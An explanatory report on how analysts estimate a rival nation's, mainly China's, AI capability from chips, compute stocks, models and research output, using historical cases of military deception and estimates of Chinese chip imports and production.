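# Compute, chips, talent and model releases as indicators of a rival nation's AI capability

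## What governments want to know about a rival's AI

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) cannot observe each other's capability directly, so they infer it from indicators that outsiders can observe. Common indicators are the number of specialized chips a country makes or imports, the data centers it builds, its AI models' test scores, the papers and patents its researchers produce, and where those researchers choose to work. Most public estimates concern China and come from American, British and independent analysts, though the reasoning applies to any pair of rivals.

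Two versions of a bill before the US Congress would require regular reports on China's AI capability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) was introduced on November 21 of that year. Its sponsors want export controls, the rules on which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China, to keep pace with what China can do. Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* on August 7, 2026. Both versions would require a first report within 180 days of enactment and another each year for three years. The Secretary of Commerce would be solely responsible for the reports under the House version but would share the work with the Secretary of State under the Senate version, which would also require them to compare Chinese figures with American and allied ones wherever a comparison applies.

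The Senate version has sixteen items, several of which follow the chip supply chain. For chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, the two departments would report speed, memory, manufacturing cost, the number produced in the past year and a projection for the next. For chip factories, they would report monthly capacity, the share of it that goes to AI chips, and yield, the fraction of finished chips that work. There are separate items for memory plants, Chinese makers of chipmaking machines and chip-design software. Another covers the models' size, the computation used to train them, their test scores, and their skill at hacking, biology and AI research. The list also covers papers, patents, the number of researchers, public and foreign funding, the locations and power capacity of data centers, the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, and the American chips that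 reach China in violation of export controls.

Both bills are still proposals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on January 21, 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, James Moylan of Guam, offered nearly the same text as an addition to the annual defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Senate bill has only been introduced, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker entry, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026).

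A separate request came from the House Committee on Appropriations, which drafts the government's spending bills. In spring 2026 it proposed that the State Department review China's AI within 180 days, according to *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*, a South China Morning Post story reprinted in The Star. The department would name the leading Chinese AI companies and use independent public tests to compare Chinese and American progress toward AI that does research on its own and can "self-improve performance without human intervention". The House passed the State Department spending bill 217 to 209 on July 15 and sent it to the Senate, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

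### The basic terms

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up nearly all the work of a modern AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. A model is a mathematical function, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it does. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

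Training sets the model's weights. Chips process vast amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. For a large model, this can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the model with its finished weights to respond to a request. A training run is a one-time expense, but every answer takes more chip time. Engineers measure the text that goes in and out in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

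A model's finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run and test the model, wherever its developer is. Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, and their models are called open-weight models.

Compute can mean either the computing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation done with them. The Senate bill covers both, with one item on the capacity of China's chips and another on the total number of operations behind each model.

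Chips differ greatly in speed, so a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after an Nvidia data-center chip of 2022. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse precision that suffices for much AI work.) For a mixed collection the sum is

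total H100e = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (peak 8-bit speed of type *i* ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100).

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips with 40 percent of an H100's peak speed and 50,000 chips with twice its peak speed. The slower chips add 40,000 H100e and the faster ones 100,000, so the country's 150,000 chips amount to 140,000 H100e. A country's compute stock is this total for all the AI chips in it at a given date. The conversion accounts only for peak speed. Memory and the speed of the links between chips also limit what a cluster can do, which is presumably why the Senate bill has separate entries for them.

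A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems, with a scoring rule that lets analysts compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can stop being one when better models are built. The capability lag between two countries is the time between the leader's model reaching a given level of performance and the rival's model reaching it.

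### Four meanings of "AI capability"

People who ask how capable China's AI is may mean how good its best model is, how many copies of it the country can run, how capable the country is of making the next model, or what its armed forces and economy do with AI. A country can rank differently on each of these, and assessing each takes different evidence.

| Meaning | A natural unit | What the Senate bill would collect on it |
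|---|---|---|
| Best model | Benchmark score, or capability lag in months | Test scores; skill at hacking, biology and AI research; comparison with the top American models |
| Copies it can run | H100e available for running models | Computing capacity of the five best-equipped Chinese organizations; computing rented abroad; tokens processed worldwide |
| Capacity to make the next model | H100e available for training; chips made per year; number of researchers | Plant capacity and yield; chipmaking machines; research staff; funding |
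| Use | Share of people, firms or military units that use AI | Use by the army, government, finance, health care and other sectors; applications; humanoid robots |

Most headlines about who is ahead compare each country's best model. In a 2026 article on American AI strategy, The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cited assessments that put Chinese open-weight models three to six months behind the best American ones, and a broader estimate closer to seven months. These estimates cover models that testers can access. Carlos Perez, director of security intelligence at the firm TrustedSec, said in the same article that China also operates models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. The real gap also depends on any models American companies have held back.

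Two countries with the same best model can differ widely in how much work they get from it. Suppose each running copy needs eight chips. A country that can spare 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies, and one that can spare 800,000 can run 100,000. The second country can search ten times as much software for flaws in a day, or write ten times as much code. Benchmark scores don't measure this difference, so estimates of compute matter even to an analyst who can test the rival's best model directly.

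The capacity to make the next model depends on chips for training and experiments, a continuing supply of more chips, skilled researchers, and money. A country can have a very good model but little of this capacity if it downloaded another country's open-weight model or relied on distillation (training its own model on the outputs of someone else's). A country with many chips and researchers may have a weak best model this year and a strong one next year. Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines mainly limit this capacity and the number of copies of a model a rival can run, but they do little about a model whose weights the rival already has.

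The appropriators are interested in AI that does research without people, which would link these meanings. If models can do a large part of AI research, a country can use its best model and spare chips to build a better model, and the number of copies it can run affects its capacity to build the next one. The Senate bill has a matching entry on whether each Chinese model can "substantially automate or accelerate" AI research. Public benchmarks can show whether a released model has the necessary skills, but they can't show how much of its own work a laboratory has handed over to models, because that happens inside the laboratory.

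The United States is strong in one sense of AI capability and weak in another. Its companies have led in frontier models, yet it ranks 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 percent, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures reported by The Cipher Brief. Singapore, which has not produced a frontier model, is at 61 percent, and the United Arab Emirates is at 54. The article draws a parallel with slow adoption at the Pentagon, but the figures cover civilian use and are weak evidence about military adoption.

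People disagree about how much a lead in models matters to military strength. The article argues that a few months' lead means almost nothing on the battlefield, since armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official now at the security firm Binary Defense, makes a related point in the article: once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whichever side deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems. This reasoning is persuasive for weapons and planning staffs but less so for hacking, where a small team can benefit from a better model without new equipment or doctrine, and a few months' lead might be enough. An analyst therefore has to know which use is in question before judging whether a six-month lag is large or small, and composite rankings that merge everything into one national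 score hide the differences between uses.

### Inputs and outputs

The indicators fall into two groups. Inputs are what a country needs to build and run AI: chips, electric power, people and money. Outputs are what its laboratories produce: models, papers and patents.

Inputs are evidence of what a rival could do. A country needs chips and power before it can train a model, so a change in inputs may also give early warning of a change in models. But inferring a model from a chip plant takes many steps. An analyst must estimate how many chips the plant makes, how many of them work, how many end up in one place, how much of the time they run, and how well the engineers use them. These estimates are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If four of them are each 20 percent too high, the result is about twice the true value (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

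Judging capability from outputs requires far fewer inferences. If a model solves a hard problem in a test, its developer can build a model that solves it, regardless of earlier beliefs about the country's chips. But outputs appear only after the developer has used the chips, power and staff needed to produce them, and the developer chooses which to release. A published model therefore establishes a minimum for the rival's capability but leaves the maximum unknown. Papers and patents are less direct evidence because they record ideas, which a laboratory may never turn into a working system, and a laboratory may keep its best ideas secret.

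Some of what Congress has asked for fits neither group. The army's use of a model is a matter of deployment, for which analysts need other evidence, such as surveys and purchasing records. The Senate bill's items on Chinese regulation, diplomacy over technical standards and the effectiveness of American export controls concern policy, though each may help explain a change in the numbers.

### Who makes the estimates

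The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main public tester of Chinese models and has also measured China's capability lag. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Star reported that Congress gave NIST $10 million for fiscal year 2026 to test China's frontier models and estimate the gap with American ones. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Outside government, the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip stocks, data centers and model performance, and think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology study supply chains, researchers and military purchasing.

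Intelligence agencies can add intercepted communications, human sources and better satellite images, but they classify most of their conclusions and publish only occasional judgments. The annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released on March 18, 2026 describes China as "the most capable competitor in this field" (quoted in The Cipher Brief), aiming to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Readers cannot tell from such a judgment how many chips the agencies think China has, or how sure they are.

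The Senate bill would make part of this public in an unclassified main report, with an optional classified annex. The public part would have to cover past and projected production of Chinese AI chips and the spread of Chinese AI technology to other countries, subject to the protection of intelligence sources. The departments would draw on existing intelligence reports and could consult companies, universities and news organizations. Another proposal, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would create a cell at the Pentagon to track China's progress on advanced AI continuously, in coordination with the intelligence agencies.

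The Chinese government has the same problem assessing American AI and, to some degree, its own companies. One item in the U.S. Senate bill concerns what the Chinese Communist Party does to "reduce strategic surprise", for instance by making developers disclose information about their systems or hand models over to the government. Such powers don't extend to foreign developers. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret, so a Chinese analyst can query their released models but cannot examine their internals, whereas an American analyst can download many of China's best models. Chinese analysts tend to have the advantage on inputs, because large publicly traded American companies must tell investors what they spend on buildings and equipment, and the local press and planning authorities follow new data centers closely.

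## What makes an indicator trustworthy when the rival may be deceiving

A government may mislead its rivals about its strength, either hiding a weapon so that they don't prepare for it or exaggerating one to frighten them. It also controls much of the evidence that foreign analysts see, so anyone who estimates a rival's AI capability from chip counts or test scores has to ask whether the rival could have manipulated the numbers. Political scientists and intelligence services worked on this problem long before AI.

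### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew the standard distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action, such as a minister's speech, that a state can produce whether or not what it conveys is true. An index is evidence that observers trust because they believe it is tied to the capability itself. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes indices as too costly, or too basic to what the state is, to fake. Scholars now commonly call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals".

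A conversation contains both signals and indices. A speaker chooses the words, but a change in tone or heart rate may give away a lie, as Kecskemeti explained in a 1972 review of the book. In AI, a ministry's announcement that a national laboratory has caught up with the best American model is a signal. The electricity that the laboratory's data center uses is an index, because training a large model requires electricity.

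Jervis's definition of an index depends on what observers believe, and observers can be wrong. They can also be deceived, because a state that learns which evidence its rival trusts knows what to fake. Much of Jervis's book is about how states manipulate indices as well as signals.

An index can lose its value when the rival learns that it is being watched, as happened with Soviet submarines during the Cold War. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that in the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would respond, for instance by building quieter boats. Then a spy ring in the US Navy, led by John Walker, gave the secret away. The Soviet navy switched to longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where it could protect them,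 and the United States took years to regain part of its ability to track them.

By the 1980s, American admirals were telling Congress in public testimony that they could again track Soviet submarines. Long explains in International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that they did so because the Americans had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew exactly what was wrong.

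An analyst can have two different reasons to trust an index. The first is that it is hard-to-fake evidence, meaning that the rival either cannot falsify it or could do so only by giving up more than it is willing to, as with the noisy submarines of the 1980s. The second is that the rival may not know anyone is watching, as in the 1960s. This second reason can stop holding without the analyst noticing, and it is hard to preserve when reporting is public. If the Senate's bill on China's AI becomes law, Chinese officials will learn from its sixteen items which figures Washington collects. Independent researchers who publish their methods so that others can check them also reveal those methods to the rival.

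### Three tests

An analyst can put the same three questions to any indicator.

- Validity: does the indicator rise and fall with the capability in question?
- Measurement error: how far from the truth is the measured value likely to be, even if nobody is cheating?
- Cost of faking: what would the rival have to spend or give up to make the indicator look lower than it should, and what would it take to make it look higher?

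An indicator can be easy to measure and still be invalid. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation about Cold War navies. Soviet designers crowded their ships' upper decks with missiles, guns and antennas, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. Anyone could count the weapons on deck, and the Soviet ships looked stronger, but Luttwak judged the American ships far superior.

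Random measurement errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate. A systematic error, such as habitually counting the same aircraft twice, stays the same size however often the analyst repeats the count, and may go unnoticed because the repeated counts agree.

Faking an indicator is often much easier in one direction than the other. A strong chess player can lose on purpose, but a weak one can't beat a grandmaster at will, so a win over a grandmaster is good evidence of strength while a loss is poor evidence of weakness. Likewise, an indicator that a rival can easily lower but would find hard to raise gives a minimum for its capability. If raising it is easy and lowering it is hard, the indicator gives a maximum.

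### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio. For the question of whether a rival has a secret project, it is

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the project exists) ÷ P(evidence if it does not),

where P means "the probability of". A ratio above 1 favors the project's existence, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless. The ratio changes an earlier belief according to Bayes' rule:

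new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A boastful speech is weak evidence that a government has a weapon if the government would be about as likely to make the speech without it. A unilateral cut in armaments is more informative about intentions. Yarhi-Milo notes in a 2013 article on how governments judge their adversaries that such a cut reduces a state's ability to fight. A state preparing an attack would therefore be unlikely to make one.

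Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a secret project exists, then search for it and find nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to find a project if there was one. The table covers 1,000 imaginary cases, 100 of which have a real project, and assumes that the search never raises a false alarm.

| | Search would find a real project 80% of the time | Search would find a real project 30% of the time |
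|---|---|---|
| Real projects | 100 | 100 |
| Projects found | 80 | 30 |
| Projects missed | 20 | 70 |
| All searches that find nothing | 920 | 970 |
| Chance of a project after finding nothing | 20 ÷ 920 ≈ 2% | 70 ÷ 970 ≈ 7% |

Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for the good search and 0.7 for the poor one. After the good search, analysts can nearly dismiss the idea that there is a hidden data center, but the poor one should hardly change their minds. Finding nothing means little unless analysts also estimate how likely they were to detect a hidden data center, which depends on the size of the site and what it gives off.

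Repeating a poor search helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If five independent searches each have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project, the chance that all five miss it is about 17 percent. But if the project is underground, five satellite passes will all miss it for the same reason, and analysts learn no more from five passes than from one.

Deception weakens evidence by moving its likelihood ratio toward 1. A rival that hides its project better might lower the chance that a search finds it from 80 percent to 30, which makes an empty search much weaker evidence that no project exists. A rival without a project can build decoys. Suppose a search finds a real project 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A find is then 16 times as likely if there is a project as if there isn't, and it raises the probability of a project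 from 10 percent to 64. If decoys push the false alarm rate to 40 percent, the ratio falls to 2 and the same find raises the probability only to 18 percent. Decoys also help a rival that has a project, since analysts who know about them will give less weight to a genuine discovery.

### When states conceal and when they reveal

To guess which way a rival is likely to distort the evidence, an analyst needs to know what the rival gains from looking strong or weak. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study what they call clandestine capabilities, which work only as long as the adversary doesn't know about them. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it, a method of breaking into the enemy's computers may stop working once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw.

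Such a capability can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it. The adversary may well doubt a bare claim to have it, and a convincing demonstration may also show the adversary what to fix. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, described the American practice in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Green and Long use Cold War examples to argue that whether a state reveals or conceals a military capability depends mainly on whether the state has other ways of doing the same thing and how quickly the adversary could respond.

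| | Adversary can respond quickly and cheaply | Adversary would respond slowly or at great cost |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal. Example: CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems | Mixed |
| State has substitutes | Mixed | Reveal. Example: intercepted Soviet air-defense radio, which Washington disclosed after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 |

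Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in a long peacetime rivalry, where it can discourage the other side from competing at all. In a crisis, it may gain a state only a couple of years, because the adversary can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute. In a major war, he says, a state will simply use the capabilities it has.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024) is more favorable to disclosure in a crisis. Using a mathematical model of bargaining between two states, built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jensen argues that a state may disclose to replace direct military pressure, to restrain a rival that is taking dangerous risks, or to make up for setbacks in a war elsewhere. Neither this argument nor the one in *Conceal or Reveal?* has much evidence behind it. Jensen's rests on the model, and the main test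 in *Conceal or Reveal?* is one extended case study of American anti-submarine warfare.

States can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. AI companies do something similar when they sell access to a model but keep its weights and training methods secret. In *Correspondence*, a reply to Green and Long's article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) add that disclosing a technology also risks spreading it.

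States make some disclosures to get rivals to waste money. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes how a state can provoke competitors into paying for defenses against a capability they only partly understand. An exaggerated capability may serve that purpose as well as a real one.

This reasoning suggests that AI indicators will err in different directions. A country has good reason to hide a model's success at finding software flaws, since its targets could then patch them. Revealing a large stock of chips does not make the chips less useful, but it may lead a rival to tighten export controls. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips will want to keep quiet about them, while a Chinese chipmaker may want to boast to investors. Beijing might welcome the boast if it persuades Washington that export controls have failed, or regret it if Washington responds by restricting more chipmaking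 machines. The same government can have reasons to inflate one indicator and hide another, so an analyst cannot apply a single correction for "Chinese deception" to all of them.

### The bomber gap: inflation

CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans*, a brief dated June 15, 1955, noted a "surprising new policy" of seeking international publicity for Soviet aircraft. Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto had called the American air display obsolete and told people to watch for something new at the upcoming Aviation Day in Moscow.

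At the July 3 show at Tushino airfield, long-range bombers flew past the foreign military attachés, circled back out of sight and flew past again. Accounts differ on the numbers. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that the same ten Bear and Bison bombers passed the reviewing stand six times, while MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*, a company blog post, reports that observers counted about 28 Bisons. According to MiGFlug, the CIA used the count to project 800 Bisons by 1960, though the Soviet Union built only about 93 in total. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow planned the deception or Western analysts misled themselves.

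If ten aircraft did produce 28 sightings, double counting explains a roughly threefold error. The projection was more than eight times too high, so the rest of the error must have come from assumptions about how fast the factories would build aircraft. A display can at best show the minimum number of aircraft in existence, not the rate of production, and even that minimum is reliable only if observers can be sure they counted no aircraft twice.

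The fly-past was also easy to fake, since circling back uses only a few minutes of fuel. Observers would have seen a long stream of bombers whether the Soviet fleet was large or small, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The CIA's own brief had given them reason for caution by showing that the Soviets were eager for an audience.

An exaggerated estimate suited American advocates of air power, who wanted a larger air force and so had little reason to look for the flaw in it. In January 1948 a presidential commission had already asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable, and the push for higher production intensified after the show, according to Arms Control Wonk.

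Better evidence came in July 1956, when American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them, according to the C&E Museum. Their absence was good evidence because a large bomber on an airfield is hard to miss from above, and a fleet of hundreds would have needed bases. Based on the photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers.

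The argument in Washington continued anyway. The CIA had to keep the U-2 secret, so it did not identify the source of the new production figures it issued in November 1956. American officials faced a version of the conceal-or-reveal problem inside their own government, because they could have settled the dispute by showing the photographs, but that would have revealed how they got them.

The agency continued to watch parades. CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) lists 178 aircraft by type, among them 10 Bisons, 9 Bears and 45 smaller Badger bombers, in a six-minute fly-past over Moscow. Bombers had little time to circle back and be counted twice, so the figures are more believable as a minimum, though they don't show how many bombers stayed on the ground.

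### The missing physics papers: concealment that revealed

In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier, was serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army. He looked through foreign physics journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, no one in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own bomb program.

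He was right about the secrecy, which physicists in the West had started themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how one group tried in the spring of 1939 to persuade others to hold back papers on chain reactions, the process that makes a bomb possible. They wanted to keep the knowledge from Nazi Germany, but any specialist with access to a library could see the gap they left in the published research.

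The strength of Flyorov's inference depends on how likely the silence in the journals would have been without a bomb project. The war had moved many physicists to radar and other work, and journals might not have reached the Soviet Union. But fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics in 1939, so it was unlikely to vanish from several countries' journals by chance. A reader had to know how active the field had been to notice the silence. Suppose the silence had a 90 percent probability if the United States had a secret project and 10 percent if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 9, which raises a prior of 10 percent to 50 percent.

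Flyorov couldn't tell from the silence in the journals how large a project was. He suspected Germany as well as the Americans and British, and the journals looked much the same in both cases, but the German uranium project never came close to a bomb.

Flyorov's letter deserves less credit for the Soviet bomb than popular accounts sometimes give it. Soviet intelligence had reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Scientists and spies' reports both prodded Stalin to begin a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, as the editorial summary to a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, explains. The authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился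 русский физик Георгий Флёров*. His inference was sound, but the government also had independent evidence for the same conclusion, and the two together were much stronger than either alone.

The case also shows why good concealment is hard. A government can easily withhold papers. To hide the fact that it is withholding them, it would have to keep the journals full of convincing but harmless work, which takes up the time of the scientists it needs. An analyst who sees a drop in a country's AI papers faces Flyorov's question again, though commercial secrecy is now a common innocent explanation.

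### German tanks: evidence nobody thought to fake

During the Second World War the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making. Spies and prisoners gave very high figures. Economists at the American embassy in London instead used the serial numbers on captured and destroyed tanks, especially the gearbox numbers, which ran in unbroken sequences.

In the simplest version, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total *N*. The Allies capture *k* tanks at random, and the highest serial number among them is *m*. The best estimate of the total is

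N = m + m/k − 1.

Suppose they capture five tanks, with the numbers 14, 37, 52, 61 and 88. Then *m* is 88, *k* is 5, and the estimate is 88 + 17.6 − 1 = 104.6, or about 105 tanks.

The formula works because the captures are random, so the gap between the highest captured number, 88, and the end of the series should be about as long as the other gaps. The five captured tanks split the 83 unseen numbers below 88 into gaps of 13, 22, 14, 8 and 26, which average 16.6. Adding 16.6 to 88 gives 104.6.

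The same sample also shows how far off the estimate might be. The total can't be less than 88, the highest number seen. If it were 158, five random tanks would all have numbers of 88 or below only about 5 percent of the time, so a total much larger than that is unlikely. With twenty captured tanks, the same 5 percent limit would be only about 15 percent above the highest number.

After the war, analysts could compare the estimates with German production records. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published the results in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947).

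| Month | Conventional intelligence estimate | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high for the first month, 10 percent too low for the second and 4 percent too low for the third. Conventional intelligence estimates were too high by a factor of four to eight each time.

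Serial numbers did well on validity because German factories stamped one on each gearbox for their own purposes, such as tracing faulty parts. The measurement error was small, and the Allies could calculate it. But the numbers were very easy to fake. Using only every second number would have roughly doubled the Allied estimate, while starting again from 1 every few months would have pushed it far below the truth. The method worked because the Germans did not know that anyone was collecting the numbers.

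## Counting the chips inside a country

Analysts build up a country's compute stock much as a shopkeeper takes inventory, by adding what has come in and subtracting what has broken:

compute stock = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − failed chips.

The analyst Aqib Zakaria worked through this sum for China in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

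| Term | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's accounts; chip prices |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chinese company reports; analysts' estimates for Huawei |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Indictments, journalism, a simulation |
| Remote compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Reports on overseas data centers, a simulation |
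| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The headline figure of 2.8 million H100e includes about a million of remote compute, which Chinese firms use in data centers abroad. The stock inside China is the sum of the first three rows, about 1.8 million H100e.

The interval for the total runs from the sum of the four lower limits to the sum of the four upper limits, which would be right if all four terms were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the usual approximation (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million for the total and 1.4 to 2.7 million for the chips in China. But these narrower ranges still depend on the accuracy of the intervals used to calculate them. Zakaria writes that he is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, which is much less precise than a range of 1.8 to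 4.8 million.

Zakaria doesn't subtract anything for failed chips. This should make little difference, because most of the stock is recent. Chips based on Nvidia's 2020 design, the A100, make up about 100,000 H100e of the legal imports, so scrapping all of them would reduce the stock inside China by less than 6 percent. But smuggled chips may break down sooner or stay broken longer, since Nvidia would not service them.

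A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the work that China's chips do and also arrived at 2.8 million. The match is only weak support for that figure, because the article assumed that 20 percent of the chips are busy at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would have given 1.9 million.

A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites an official number for China's AI compute, from a speech on the website of the country's National Data Administration. The speech put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the agency counted 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast. Without knowing which it counted, outsiders can't tell whether the official number matches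 the estimate.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because the sellers are American companies that must publish accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not its sales of each chip, though its executives often say which chips the revenue came from. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk used, divides the revenue from each chip by an estimated price. China bought almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. At about $12,000 each, that comes to 1.5 million chips.

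Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provided a check on this method in late 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8 percent too high, and 2.5 million for Blackwell, about 15 percent too low. These errors are small by the standards of this field.

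| Chip | Legal sales to China ended | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Various | 35,500 | 0.19 to 0.66 | 22,000 |

Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and estimating how many went to China is guesswork, which accounts for most of the interval around the legal total. The later Nvidia chips in the table are easier to count because Nvidia made them specifically for China. The table also shows how much the unit matters. China bought thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but they provided only twice as many H100e. H100e doesn't measure memory speed, and ChinaTalk notes that the H20's fast memory may make it better than an H100 for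 answering users' requests.

Permission to export chips is a poor guide to what arrives. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and better memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that if China received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029.

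In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By August, the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Those 20,000 chips would add about 1 percent to the stock inside China. In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 there (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). An analyst who had counted three million H200s based on the December decision would have more than doubled their estimate of China's stock.

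### Domestic production

ChinaTalk considers domestic production the next most reliable term, because many figures come from company reports. For example, Cambricon, a chip designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported in its annual report that it sold 117,436 units in 2025. Some were small, cheap chips for use outside data centers. Epoch AI estimated their number from their revenue, subtracted it from the total, and got about 110,000 AI chips.

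Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold 25,000 chips in 2024, and a disclosure by the company provides a partial check on that figure. Cambricon reported that one customer, which many observers think is ByteDance, accounted for 79 percent of its revenue that year. Independent reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips, which would be 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimate.

But Cambricon's chips make up only about 5 percent of the domestic term, while Huawei's make up 78 percent. Huawei is not a listed company and does not publish its chip sales, so Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000 chips and the investment research firm Bernstein put it at 700,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had made a detailed estimate of about that size. McGuire had used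 800,000 as a deliberately extreme scenario, twice the highest public estimate he knew of. He also attributed a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, far below the SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI used.

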